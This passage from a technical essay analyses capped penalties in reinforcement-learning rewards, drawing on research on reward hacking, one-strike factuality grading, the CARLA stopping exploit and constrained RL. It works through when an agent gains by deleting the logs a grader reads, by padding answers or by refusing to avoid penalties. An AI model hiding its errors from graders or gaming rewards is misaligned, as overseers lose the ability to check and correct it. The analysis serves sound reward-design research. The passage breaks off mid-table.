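People and policies may also respond differently to the size of a penalty. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024) concludes that certain and swift punishment deters crime better than severe punishment. A policy trained on average reward is closer to Becker's risk-neutral offender, for whom doubling the penalty makes up for halving the detection rate. The experiments on rare hazards showed that normalisation within a group can weaken the effect of penalty size, but this is caused by the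 algorithm, not by anything like an offender's attitude to risk.

The incentive to remove a witness has a direct counterpart in AI training when an agent can delete or alter the record a grader reads. Suppose an agent has made thirty errors, each with a penalty of 0.3, and deleting its log would cut the chance that the grader finds them from 80% to 10%. Without a cap, deletion lowers the expected penalty by 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If the grader notices 30% of deletions, it must add a penalty of at least 21 for each one it notices to remove the incentive. If the total penalty for the errors is capped at 1, deletion lowers the expected penalty by only 0.7, and an added penalty of about 2.3 is enough.

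A cap can therefore reduce the incentive to hide errors, but only if the penalty for hiding them is outside the cap. If the same cap of 1 covers both the errors and the hiding, the agent faces an expected penalty of 0.8 if it leaves the log alone and at most 0.4 if it deletes the log, so no penalty for deletion can deter it. California already makes this kind of exception by allowing full consecutive terms for certain crimes against witnesses, while most other additional crimes bring only one-third of the term. Ashworth and Wasik argue that concealing evidence or bribing a witness should add significantly to the total sentence.

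## What training experiments show about errors beyond a cap

No published experiment seems to have tested the prediction directly. A direct test would involve training the same model on the same task twice, with the same penalty capped in one run and uncapped in the other, and counting the errors in each output. The most useful figure would be the average number of errors in outputs that have any, because a cap could make such outputs rarer without reducing the number of errors in each. Several experiments come close, but each changes something else along with the cap or measures something other than errors.

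### A search rewriter that hit its length limit

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform to take into account the video the user watched before searching. The reward is higher when the rewritten query matches videos that users click and lower when it matches videos they ignore. The relevance model that does the matching reads at most 30 tokens, because the live system cuts rewrites off at that length.

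During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week and more of them hit the 30-token limit, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes. The rewriting model had learned to add phrases covering several things the user might mean, which the relevance model scored too highly. Continuing past the limit also had no effect on the reward, because the relevance model scored the same 30 tokens whether or not the rewrite had ended there.

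They fixed this by multiplying the reward by two factors, where L is the length in tokens:

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05, and 0.98 if the limit cut the rewrite off

A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses only about 3% of its reward. To measure the effect, they trained two versions of the model on the same week of data and tested both on the following week:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
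| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

This fits the prediction fairly well. Training did not restrain length where extra length did not lower the reward, and a very small penalty more than halved the number of cut-offs. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. Wen and colleagues added both factors together, and the length factor already applies from the 26th token, so it may account for much of the change. The original reward also had no capped length penalty, only a grader that ignored text past a certain point. Generation stopped at 30 tokens, so nobody could observe how far past the limit the model would have gone.

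The incident also shows how easily developers can miss behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. The team now approves each week's model only if measures such as length and cut-off rate stay within set ranges. It rejected three of the 20 models trained over the next five months on those grounds alone.

### Atari agents without clipped rewards

When van Hasselt and colleagues stopped clipping rewards in the older Pop-Art experiments, their Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts. They argue that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores rather than how much.

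Their comparison removed the clip and added rescaling at the same time. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) isolates the effect of the clip by using rescaling both with and without it. A single agent trained on all 57 games reached a median score of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. A baseline agent without rescaling reached about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards.

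Removing the clip therefore changed what the agent pursued without improving its typical score. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later agents mostly handled unclipped rewards by instead compressing the values that the network learns to predict.

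These experiments are good evidence that an agent stops pursuing a difference in outcomes once the reward no longer reflects it. They provide little evidence about repeated errors, because clipping never limited the number of events that counted toward the reward. The striking examples also involve gains rather than penalties.

### A driving score that rewarded stopping

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. A car's score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. *TransFuser* (2022) lists the original multipliers as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. Because the multipliers compound, each further collision lowers the score by less than the last. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle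 lowers the score by 40 points and the tenth by 0.4.

This is a saturating penalty, so one might expect cars to become careless after a few collisions. The reported problem was a different one: cars could raise their scores by stopping. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, explain why. If infractions shrink the factor to I for each kilometre driven, a car that stops after d kilometres of a route of length D scores about

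100 × (d / D) × I^d

This is highest at d = −1 / ln I. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own system, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km on routes of about 10 km. They programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km and tested it on the official validation routes:

| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Infraction factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
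| Includes the test town | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Excludes the test town | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Excludes the test town | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping multiplied the score by three to five, although the car drove no better. The car had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based planner, and the researchers added the stop by hand, so the car did not learn to stop. They also infer that all the good entries on the leaderboard stopped early in some way, because none completed more than 18.1% of the route. This evidence is weaker, since a car that crashes or gets stuck also fails to finish.

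CARLA's original score is a poor test of the prediction for another reason. Past infractions scale down everything the car can still earn, so they reduce the value of driving on and the loss from the next collision by the same proportion. Hitting another vehicle takes away 40% of the car's score whether it has had ten collisions or none, so its record doesn't change the best way to drive from that point. Once a capped penalty reaches its limit, further errors add nothing to it, but the agent still receives the full gain from finishing the task.

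The leaderboard later changed the formula. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that version 2.1 revised the penalty to encourage cars to complete the route. *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives what appears to be the new factor:

1 / (1 + sum of the weights of all infractions)

The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object and 0.40 for running a red light. With a steady rate of infractions, the score now always rises with distance, so stopping early no longer pays. But past infractions no longer cancel out:

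| Collisions with vehicles | Old score | Share the next one would take | New score | Share the next one would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% | 100 | 41% |
| 1 | 60 | 40% | 58.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 21.6 | 40% | 32.3 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 40% | 12.5 | 8% |

Suppose a car has completed 90% of the route and can finish only by hitting a vehicle. Under the new formula, finishing would lower the score of a car with no earlier collisions from 90 to 58.8 points, but raise the score of a car with ten from 11.3 to 11.5. Under the old formula, both cars would score higher by stopping. The revision fixed early stopping but gave cars that have already collided many times an incentive to accept another collision. It seems that no one has tested whether cars trained on this score drive worse after early collisions.

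Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different fix, which bases the factor on infractions per kilometre instead of total infractions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this version on long routes.

### One-strike rewards for factual accuracy

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from one-strike grading of long answers. This grading adds no penalty after the first error, so training with it might be expected to produce more error-free answers without improving the flawed ones. Chen and colleagues compared their one-strike reward for factual accuracy, described earlier, with a graded reward called VeriScore. For VeriScore, a language model splits an answer into claims and checks how many the evidence supports.

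| | Untrained | Graded reward | One-strike reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: false claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B: false claims on other topics | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B: general answer quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B: false claims in biographies | 81.9% | 61.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B: false claims on other topics | 50.5% | 32.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B: general answer quality | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

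The one-strike reward did at least as well on every row. It reduced both the share of answers with errors and the total number of errors. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5.

Biographies with false claims probably also had fewer of them after training. If 45.8% is an average over all the biographies, at least that share of them must contain a false claim. In that case, an overall average of 5 false claims per biography means the flawed ones averaged at most 11, compared with at least 21 before training.

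The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap, because the two rewards define an error differently. The one-strike grader accepts claims that the evidence doesn't mention, whereas VeriScore requires support for each claim. VeriScore's penalty is also capped, because the share of correct claims can't fall below zero. In an answer with eight true claims, the first false one lowers the share by 11 percentage points and the twenty-first by only 1. The policy can also offset a false claim by adding an easy true one. Chen and colleagues blame such padding, along with vague and trivially true statements, for the lower answer quality under VeriScore.

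One of their additional tests comes closer. It used the same verifier and evidence but asked for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The policy learned to write in styles the verifier overrated, and the trade-off between accuracy and quality was worse. This suggests a coarse reward can be harder to exploit than a fine one. But the rating was a general impression of accuracy, with no fixed penalty for each error, so the test doesn't compare one-strike grading with a penalty that grows with each error.

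Other researchers have not found the same advantage. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with both rewards. They measured a combined score that rises with the share of claims that are correct and, up to a limit, with the number of correct claims:

| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | One-strike reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
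| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models much. On biographies, the one-strike reward raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 39.9 to 40.1. A model that removed three-quarters of its false claims and kept the true ones should have gained far more.

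Graded rewards also have a weak record. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods for factual accuracy, though not the one-strike reward. On a common set of tests, none significantly outperformed the untrained model overall. One of the five, FactGRPO, uses a graded reward with this main term, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total:

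S / (1 + T)

The grader counted supported claims even when they were irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained such claims. So a one-strike reward may outperform a graded one because the graded one was badly designed. FactGRPO's poor result is also uncertain, because Amatya and colleagues could run only a tenth of the published training steps when they reproduced its original set-up.

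### Errors in the answers that were still flawed

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, published enough figures to calculate the number of errors in flawed answers. They gave long answers a main reward of 1 if every claim was correct and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were false gives the false claims per answer. Dividing that by the share of answers with any false claim gives the false claims per flawed answer:

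| Model and test | Clean answers, before → after | False claims per answer | False claims per flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 35% → 79% | 2.1 → 0.3 | 3.2 → 1.6 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1% → 10% | 15.9 → 8.2 | 16.1 → 9.1 |
| MiMo-7B, other long answers | 32% → 52% | 3.6 → 1.4 | 5.2 → 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 47% → 79% | 1.4 → 0.3 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
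| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5% → 44% | 11.8 → 1.9 | 12.5 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, other long answers | 38% → 73% | 2.3 → 0.4 | 3.7 → 1.5 |

False claims per flawed answer fell by between 43% and 72%, the opposite of what the simplest version of the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL term, and in that case the simplified model that treats each outcome separately predicted that the worst outputs would become a larger share of the flawed ones. The earlier example with a reference model, in which one in four flawed outputs had twenty errors both before and after training, assumed a KL term.

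The rest of the reward makes the result more surprising. Wang and colleagues subtracted up to 0.2 from answers with little information. Adding claims to a flawed answer could therefore raise its reward, and any additional false claims brought no further penalty. The models still made 32% to 62% fewer claims.

This is probably because what a neural network learns from one answer also affects its other answers. If it learns to leave out doubtful claims, some answers become error-free and others still contain errors, but fewer of them. In MiMo's biographies, most of the change came from writing less, since the share of claims that were true rose only from 19% to 27%. In Qwen's, that share rose from 29% to 76%.

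The figures count a refusal as a clean answer, and the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the biography questions. If it refused those on which it would have made the most errors, the average for the remaining flawed answers would fall even if those answers had not improved. The samples of biographies and of other long answers were also small, at 100 each. No run used an uncapped penalty, which might have reduced the errors further.

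### Why it matters how often an answer is clean

A model that writes a biography doesn't decide how many errors to make. It decides which claims to include, and each has some chance of being false. Suppose a claim has probability a of being true, and the rest of the answer has probability s of being clean. With a one-strike reward of 1 for a clean answer, including the claim lowers the expected reward by

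s × (1 − a)

Adding a claim that is 70% likely to be true raises the probability of a penalty by 0.15 if the rest of the answer has a 50% chance of being free of errors, but by only 0.003 if that chance is 1%. One-strike grading therefore discourages every doubtful claim, even the tenth, as long as the answer might still be free of errors, though the incentive nearly disappears when that is very unlikely. Uncertainty about which claims are false preserves some incentive to avoid further errors despite the cap, just as a grader that misses errors at random does.

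Training also needs some clean answers. If 32% of answers are clean, as in MiMo's other long answers before training, 95% of groups of eight contain at least one, but only 8% do if 1% are clean, as in its biographies. Every answer in the remaining groups is flawed, and the main reward doesn't distinguish between them.

MiMo still improved on biographies, probably because it learned to be cautious on easier material. For training questions without a supplied document, Wang and colleagues started from trivia questions that the model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. Chen and colleagues likewise trained on ordinary user requests, not on the biography test. One-strike grading therefore worked on biographies partly because habits carried over from prompts where error-free answers were more common.

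### Long answers and tasks where clean outputs are rare

A later study by the same group shows what happens when the reward also pays for content. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two models with a one-strike reward G, which is 1 if the grader finds support for every factual sentence and 0 otherwise. They compared it with mixtures that also reward C, the share of a checklist of important points that the answer covers. Their preferred mixture adds a small term Q for beating an earlier answer in a side-by-side comparison:

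R = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × Q

| Model and reward | Clean answers | Checklist covered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, one-strike only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixture | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, one-strike only | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
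| DeepSeek 8B, mixture | 38% | 46% | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek 8B, checklist only | 15% | 53% | 34.5 |

The mixture closely resembles the earlier case in which errors raise the reward. In a checklist with ten required points, covering one of them adds 0.032 to the reward. If a claim that covers a point is 70% likely to be true, including it lowers the expected value of the G term by 0.15 × s, where s is again the chance that the rest has no unsupported claims. Including the claim raises the expected reward whenever s is below about 21%. Once there is already one unsupported claim, adding this one does not lower the G term.

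Biographies written without reference documents are a good place to look for this effect, because fewer than 1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were clean, whichever reward it was trained with. With the one-strike reward alone, the model made about 8 claims per biography. With the mixture it made about 17 but covered hardly any more of the checklist, so most of the additional claims were probably false or unimportant. This supports the prediction but isn't conclusive, because the study doesn't report false claims per biography and every reward that included G used the same one-strike form. With the checklist reward alone, the model made about 29 claims, so the one-strike term still seems to have limited the number of claims somewhat, even though almost no answer was clean.

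When clean answers are hard to produce, one-strike grading can also fail by training the model to give answers with almost no content. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem when the KL coefficient was 0.001, and tripling it kept the answers informative.

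Refusal can be hard to detect from the training reward. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models that can decline to answer and lose points for wrong answers. The average reward rises towards zero as the model declines more often, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps, models in their experiments had stopped answering questions they could still solve.

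They also found that once most answers are refusals, normalisation within groups cancels the effect of the penalty's size, as in the earlier case of a single violation in a group. The model then learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small tool-using model on tasks that end in a single answer, changing only the form of the reward. One version rewarded only correct answers, while the other gave partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. Average accuracy over five sets of questions was 48.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 48.2% with partial credit. Of the two sets with separate figures, both improved with partial credit. The clearer gain was on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with the lower accuracy of the two, where it rose from 21.1% to 22.9%. That fits the idea that all-or-nothing rewards work less well where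 success is rare, but accuracy must have fallen elsewhere, since the average barely changed. Because the answers were short, the experiment doesn't show how either reward affects repeated errors.

Long agent tasks depend more on partial credit. In the web-application training described earlier, the graded reward raised the pass rate, while the one-strike reward hardly changed it. *RLVP* (2026) reports a related result for agents that write proofs. Early in training, every attempt in a group may fail, so a reward based only on the final outcome gives no signal. Adding scores for individual steps distinguishes attempts that made progress from those that didn't. But when the agent received penalties for bad steps and no reward for success, it learned to avoid penalties by achieving nothing, and its success rate fell to zero in every run.

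These agent experiments measure success, not how many errors an agent makes after its penalty reaches the cap. The prediction matters most for an agent that makes several errors early in a long task and still has hundreds of actions left. No experiment seems to have compared how such an agent behaves after training with a capped penalty and after training with an uncapped one.

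## Bounded rewards that still charge for each further error

A designer may want to keep rewards within fixed limits and still make every further error lower the reward. Whether both are possible depends mainly on how much the policy gains from each error.

### The smallest total penalty that works

If an error raises the reward by g, it stops paying only when its marginal penalty is at least g. The total penalty for K errors is the sum of their marginal penalties, so making all of them unprofitable requires

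P(K) ≥ g × K

A penalty that can't exceed C therefore deters at most C / g errors, whatever its shape. If the grader misses some errors, the penalty must meet this condition on average, so each detected error needs a larger penalty.

Suppose the agent in the earlier database example has twenty changes to make and gains 0.02 from each check it skips. The penalty is 0.1 per skipped check, capped at 0.5. It reaches its cap after five skips, so each further skip raises the agent's score. An agent that skips five checks scores −0.4, and one that skips all twenty scores −0.1. Spreading the same 0.5 evenly over the twenty checks would deter every skip, because each would add a penalty of 0.025 and leave the agent 0.005 worse off. With forty changes, skipping every check gains 0.8, so no penalty capped at 0.5 can deter every skip.

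The penalty for each error doesn't need to be large, as long as every further error is also penalized. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for penalties proportional to the amount by which a policy exceeds a limit. A finite penalty rate is enough if it is higher than the extra reward that one more unit of violation would bring at the best permitted policy. In the database example, any rate above 0.02 per skipped check is enough.

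The limit depends on the gain from each error keeping its full size. If the designer applies a curve to the whole score, including the gain, the gain and the penalty shrink together. With an uncapped penalty of 0.1 per skipped check, each skip lowers the raw score by 0.08 after counting the gain. A sigmoid turns that score into rewards of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.17 for 0, 5 and 20 skips, and every further skip lowers the reward. But the differences become very small for very bad outputs, and adding a speed bonus after the sigmoid would restore the limit.

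The table compares several penalties in this example. The marginal penalty has to be above 0.02 to deter an error.

| Penalty for k errors | Total for 5 | Total for 20 | Added by the 1st | Added by the 6th | Added by the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cap: min(0.1k, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher cap: min(0.1k, 2) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of opportunities: 0.5k / 20 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
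| Flattening curve: 0.5k / (1 + k) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Log-sigmoid, explained below | 0.43 | 1.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Moving the cap or dividing by opportunities

The simplest remedy is to set the cap high enough to cover the penalty for the worst output the policy can produce. The database task has only twenty checks to skip, so a cap of 2 is always high enough. In an open-ended task, the designer has to guess how bad the worst output could be.

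The higher cap brings back the earlier problem, where one huge penalty obscures smaller differences within a group. Suppose a GRPO group has six careful episodes, one episode with a single skipped check, and one with twenty. The advantages of a careful episode and the one-skip episode differ by about 2.0 under the original cap but by only 0.15 under the higher one. A large total penalty can also make the task not worth attempting, as in the earlier case of an agent that sometimes misunderstands its instructions.

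Dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities keeps the penalty within the original limit of 0.5. It also lowers the penalty for the first error from 0.1 to 0.025, which is easily lost among other differences in reward. This method works best when the task fixes the number of opportunities. If the policy can add opportunities, it can lower its penalty with harmless filler. An answer with five false claims among twenty has a penalty of 0.125, and adding twenty true but trivial claims would halve it. The policies trained with VeriScore padded their answers in this way, and VeriScore's penalty also flattened as false claims accumulated.

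### Curves that flatten slowly

A curve such as k / (1 + k) keeps rising with each error, but it puts half of the maximum penalty on the first one. In the table, the fifth error adds a penalty of 0.017, less than the 0.02 it gains, so this curve deters only four errors, while the original cap deters five.

A slower curve, C × k / (m + k), spreads the penalty better. The 20th error then adds

C × m / ((m + 20) × (m + 19))

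This is largest when m is about 19.5, where it equals 0.0128 × C. C must be about 1.56 for it to reach 0.02. The best curve of this family therefore needs almost four times the limit of an evenly spread penalty, because it puts more than necessary on the early errors and leaves some for errors beyond the 20th. A flattening curve makes sense if outputs with many errors are rare or if the policy gains almost nothing from further errors. If the policy always gains the same amount from an error, a straight line makes the best use of a fixed limit.

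### Flattening only the good end

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a curve that flattens for good outputs and stays nearly straight for bad ones. They take the reward model's score r for an answer, subtract the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt, and use

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the sigmoid. Well above the reference score, u levels off just below 0. Well below it, u falls by almost a full point for each point of r. For the table, each error lowers r by 1, an output without errors scores level with the reference, and the result is multiplied by 0.1. The first error then adds 0.06 to the penalty and every error from the sixth onwards adds about 0.10.

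This transformation has an upper limit but no lower one. Like a ceiling on the reward, it also barely penalises errors in excellent answers. If an answer scores 5 points above the reference, an error that lowers its score by 1 point reduces u by only 0.011.

Wang and colleagues derive the formula from the aim of making each answer more likely in proportion to its chance of being good. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL term then requires the reward to be the logarithm of that chance. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01.

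The same reasoning gives a graded version of one-strike grading. If an answer has to be good in several independent respects, the chance that it is good in all of them is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. Each weakness therefore adds its own penalty. Wang and colleagues use this to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, but a designer could treat every factual claim as a separate requirement. A claim with a 10% chance of being true would then add a penalty of 2.3, even if the rest of the answer was already wrong.

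The experiments used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. At every distance from the original model, models trained on the transformed score won more comparisons than models trained on the raw score, according to two different judges. They also produced fewer answers with extremely high scores, which suggests less reward hacking, and fewer with very low scores. A penalty that keeps growing as answers get worse should reduce very low scores in this way. But the raw score also has no lower limit, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a cap.

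The reference score strongly affects results. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 answers from the original model. When every prompt had the same reference score, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues described earlier, the log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking.

### Ranking outputs

A designer can also discard the size of the penalties and keep only their order. For a group of G outputs, the advantage would be

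A_i = (outputs that i beats − outputs that beat i) / (G − 1)

The rank-based reward is always between −1 and 1. If the raw score has an uncapped penalty that is larger than the gain, outputs with 0, 5 and 20 errors get rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Outputs with 20, 25 and 40 errors get the same three rewards, so the policy can learn even where a cap would have made every reward equal. The limit on total penalties doesn't apply, because ranking also removes the size of the gain.

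However, ranking penalises an output that is slightly worse than the others as much as one that is far worse. Suppose one policy makes one error in every output, while another makes none in 90% of outputs and a hundred in the other 10%. The second beats the first nine times out of ten, although it averages ten errors per output. Ranking keeps an incentive to limit errors in ordinary comparisons, but it can favour a policy that occasionally makes very many errors. It also gives full weight to tiny differences, some of which will result from the grader's mistakes.

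### Penalising each error where it occurs

If the grader can locate errors, it can apply a penalty of 0.1 to each faulty step or claim instead of one total penalty to the whole output. The twentieth error then gets the same penalty as the first. Twenty errors still add up to a penalty of 2, but this satisfies the limit because no single penalty is larger than 0.1.

The summed penalty can still reach a single action through its advantage, which usually includes the rewards that follow the action. In a long episode, an early action may therefore be penalized for all twenty errors. Discounting limits this sum. If each step of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.9, even an endless series of 0.1 penalties adds up to no more than 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The gains from later errors shrink by the same factor, so no error becomes profitable. The drawback is that a reward for finishing the task fifty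 steps later shrinks to 0.5% of its size.

Separate penalties also require the grader to find each error, not just judge the whole. A mistake that causes ten later ones may receive too small a penalty. A policy can also avoid all such penalties by attempting nothing, as the proof-writing agents described earlier did.

### Ending the episode at the cap

An agent can't make further errors once an episode stops, and researchers who train simulated robots have long ended episodes early. *DeepMimic* (2018), which teaches animated characters to move, ends an episode when the character's torso or head touches the ground and gives no reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling and keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

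*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an overseer who becomes more likely to end the episode as the agent's bad actions accumulate, so each further error adds to the risk of losing all later rewards.

The strength of this deterrent depends on what the agent still has to gain. Suppose each database change earns 0.05 and the episode ends at the fifth skipped check. An agent that reaches this point after five changes loses the other fifteen, worth 0.75, but one that reaches it on the last change loses nothing. If each change instead carries a time penalty of 0.05, ending the episode after five changes avoids 0.75 in time penalties. That is more than the 0.5 penalty for the skipped checks, so the agent gains by skipping the first five checks unless the reward for finishing the task is large enough to make continuing better. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning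 algorithms, includes a simple version of this problem, in which the agent can keep moving between two states or enter a third that ends the episode. It should continue if every step earns +1 and stop immediately if every step earns −1.

Ending episodes can also make an agent too cautious. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot that was about to fail. When each stop ended the episode and the future was valued at zero, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward was zero throughout this stage of training. The solution was to still end the episode at each stop but have the critic count the estimated value of the next state. This removes the extra penalty, so the designer has to supply a suitable one separately.

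A policy trained this way is never trained to behave well after the fifth error, whatever the size of the penalty, so the method is safest when the same automatic stop applies once the agent is in use. It doesn't help with a single written answer that a grader reads only when it is complete.

### Removing the gain

The required total, g × K, is zero if errors gain nothing. In the database example, the designer could exclude the time spent on required checks from the speed bonus, so that skipping a check gains nothing. Even a very small marginal penalty would then deter every skip. With no marginal penalty, the policy would still have no incentive to skip more.

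Removing the gain from further errors is the most effective remedy where it is possible, because it makes the size of the cap much less important. But the designer has to know where the gain comes from. A false claim may raise the score a reward model gives an answer, and a forbidden shortcut may make the whole task easier to finish. Withholding all further reward once the policy reaches the cap also removes these gains, but it leaves the policy with no incentive to finish the task well.

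### Budgets with an adjustable penalty

All of these penalties require an estimate of g. Constrained RL avoids this by setting a budget d for the average cost per episode and letting training find the penalty. Tessler and colleagues used this approach in 2018 in the algorithm mentioned earlier. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and after each round it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

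where η is a small step size. The penalty rises as long as the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. Suppose the budget is one skipped check, the agent skips five, and η is 0.01. After one round λ is 0.04, already twice the gain from a skip. Because λ multiplies an uncapped count, the twentieth skip costs as much as the first. The method doesn't escape the limit on total penalties, but it finds a sufficient rate automatically.

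In the robot tests described earlier, which limited motor force to 25%, the adjustable penalty left three robots below the limit and three slightly above it, the worst at 26.7%. With this penalty, one running robot earned a reward of 1,547, whereas fixed penalty weights of 0.1 and 100 both reduced its reward to about zero. A fixed weight of 0.1 did better on one walking robot, which earned a higher reward (824 against 592) with less force, but the same weight left two other robots well over the limit.

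A budget for the average number of errors per episode can still allow many errors in a single episode. For example, an agent that makes no errors in 95% of episodes and twenty in each of the rest meets a budget of one error per episode, as does an agent that always makes one.

### Penalties after the budget runs out

Other methods apply the budget to every episode. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add the remaining budget to the agent's observations. This solves the earlier problem of a critic with no information about how close the agent is to a threshold. The agent gets its normal reward while some budget remains, but once it has overspent, it gets a fixed penalty n at every step instead. They prove that as n grows, the best achievable value approaches that of a problem in which overspending is forbidden.

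The fixed penalty strongly discourages the first violation but provides no incentive to limit later ones. After the budget runs out, the agent receives the same penalty whether its action does great harm or none. It also gains nothing from further errors, because the task reward is gone, so it is indifferent to them. If the agent can end the episode, it has a reason to do so by any means, since every remaining step brings a penalty of n.

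Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, keep the task reward and make the penalty depend on the total cost D of the episode:

penalty = 0 if D ≤ budget, and λ × D if D > budget

With a budget of four skipped checks and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for five skips and 2 for twenty. The fifth skip adds the whole 0.5, and each later one adds 0.1. The paper also analyses a penalty on the excess alone, λ × (D − budget), which would be 0.1 for five skips and 1.6 for twenty.

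Their theorems show that if every episode over budget gets the same total penalty, the best policy also solves a problem that limits how often episodes go over. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, the best policy solves a problem that limits the average excess. In the terms of the economics of crime, the flat penalty acts on the participation margin (whether an episode goes over), and the proportional one also acts on the severity margin (how far it goes over).

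Jiang and colleagues also calculate how large λ must be. To keep the chance of going over budget below α with the first of these penalties, it is enough that

λ ≥ (best reward without a budget − best reward within it) / (α × budget)

A λ of 5 is enough when the budget is 4, α is 5% and breaking the budget can gain at most 1. This guarantee is cautious, so smaller values may also work. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, λ values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, but 0.001 was hardly different from no penalty.

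### Testing a penalty on the excess

The best evidence on this choice comes from Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, UCP, tells the agent its running cost and uses an adjustable λ, but it applies λ only to the amount by which an episode exceeds its budget. They compared this with otherwise identical agents trained to keep the average cost within the budget. In one task, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25:

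| Training | Limit applies to | Task reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for many budgets | Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
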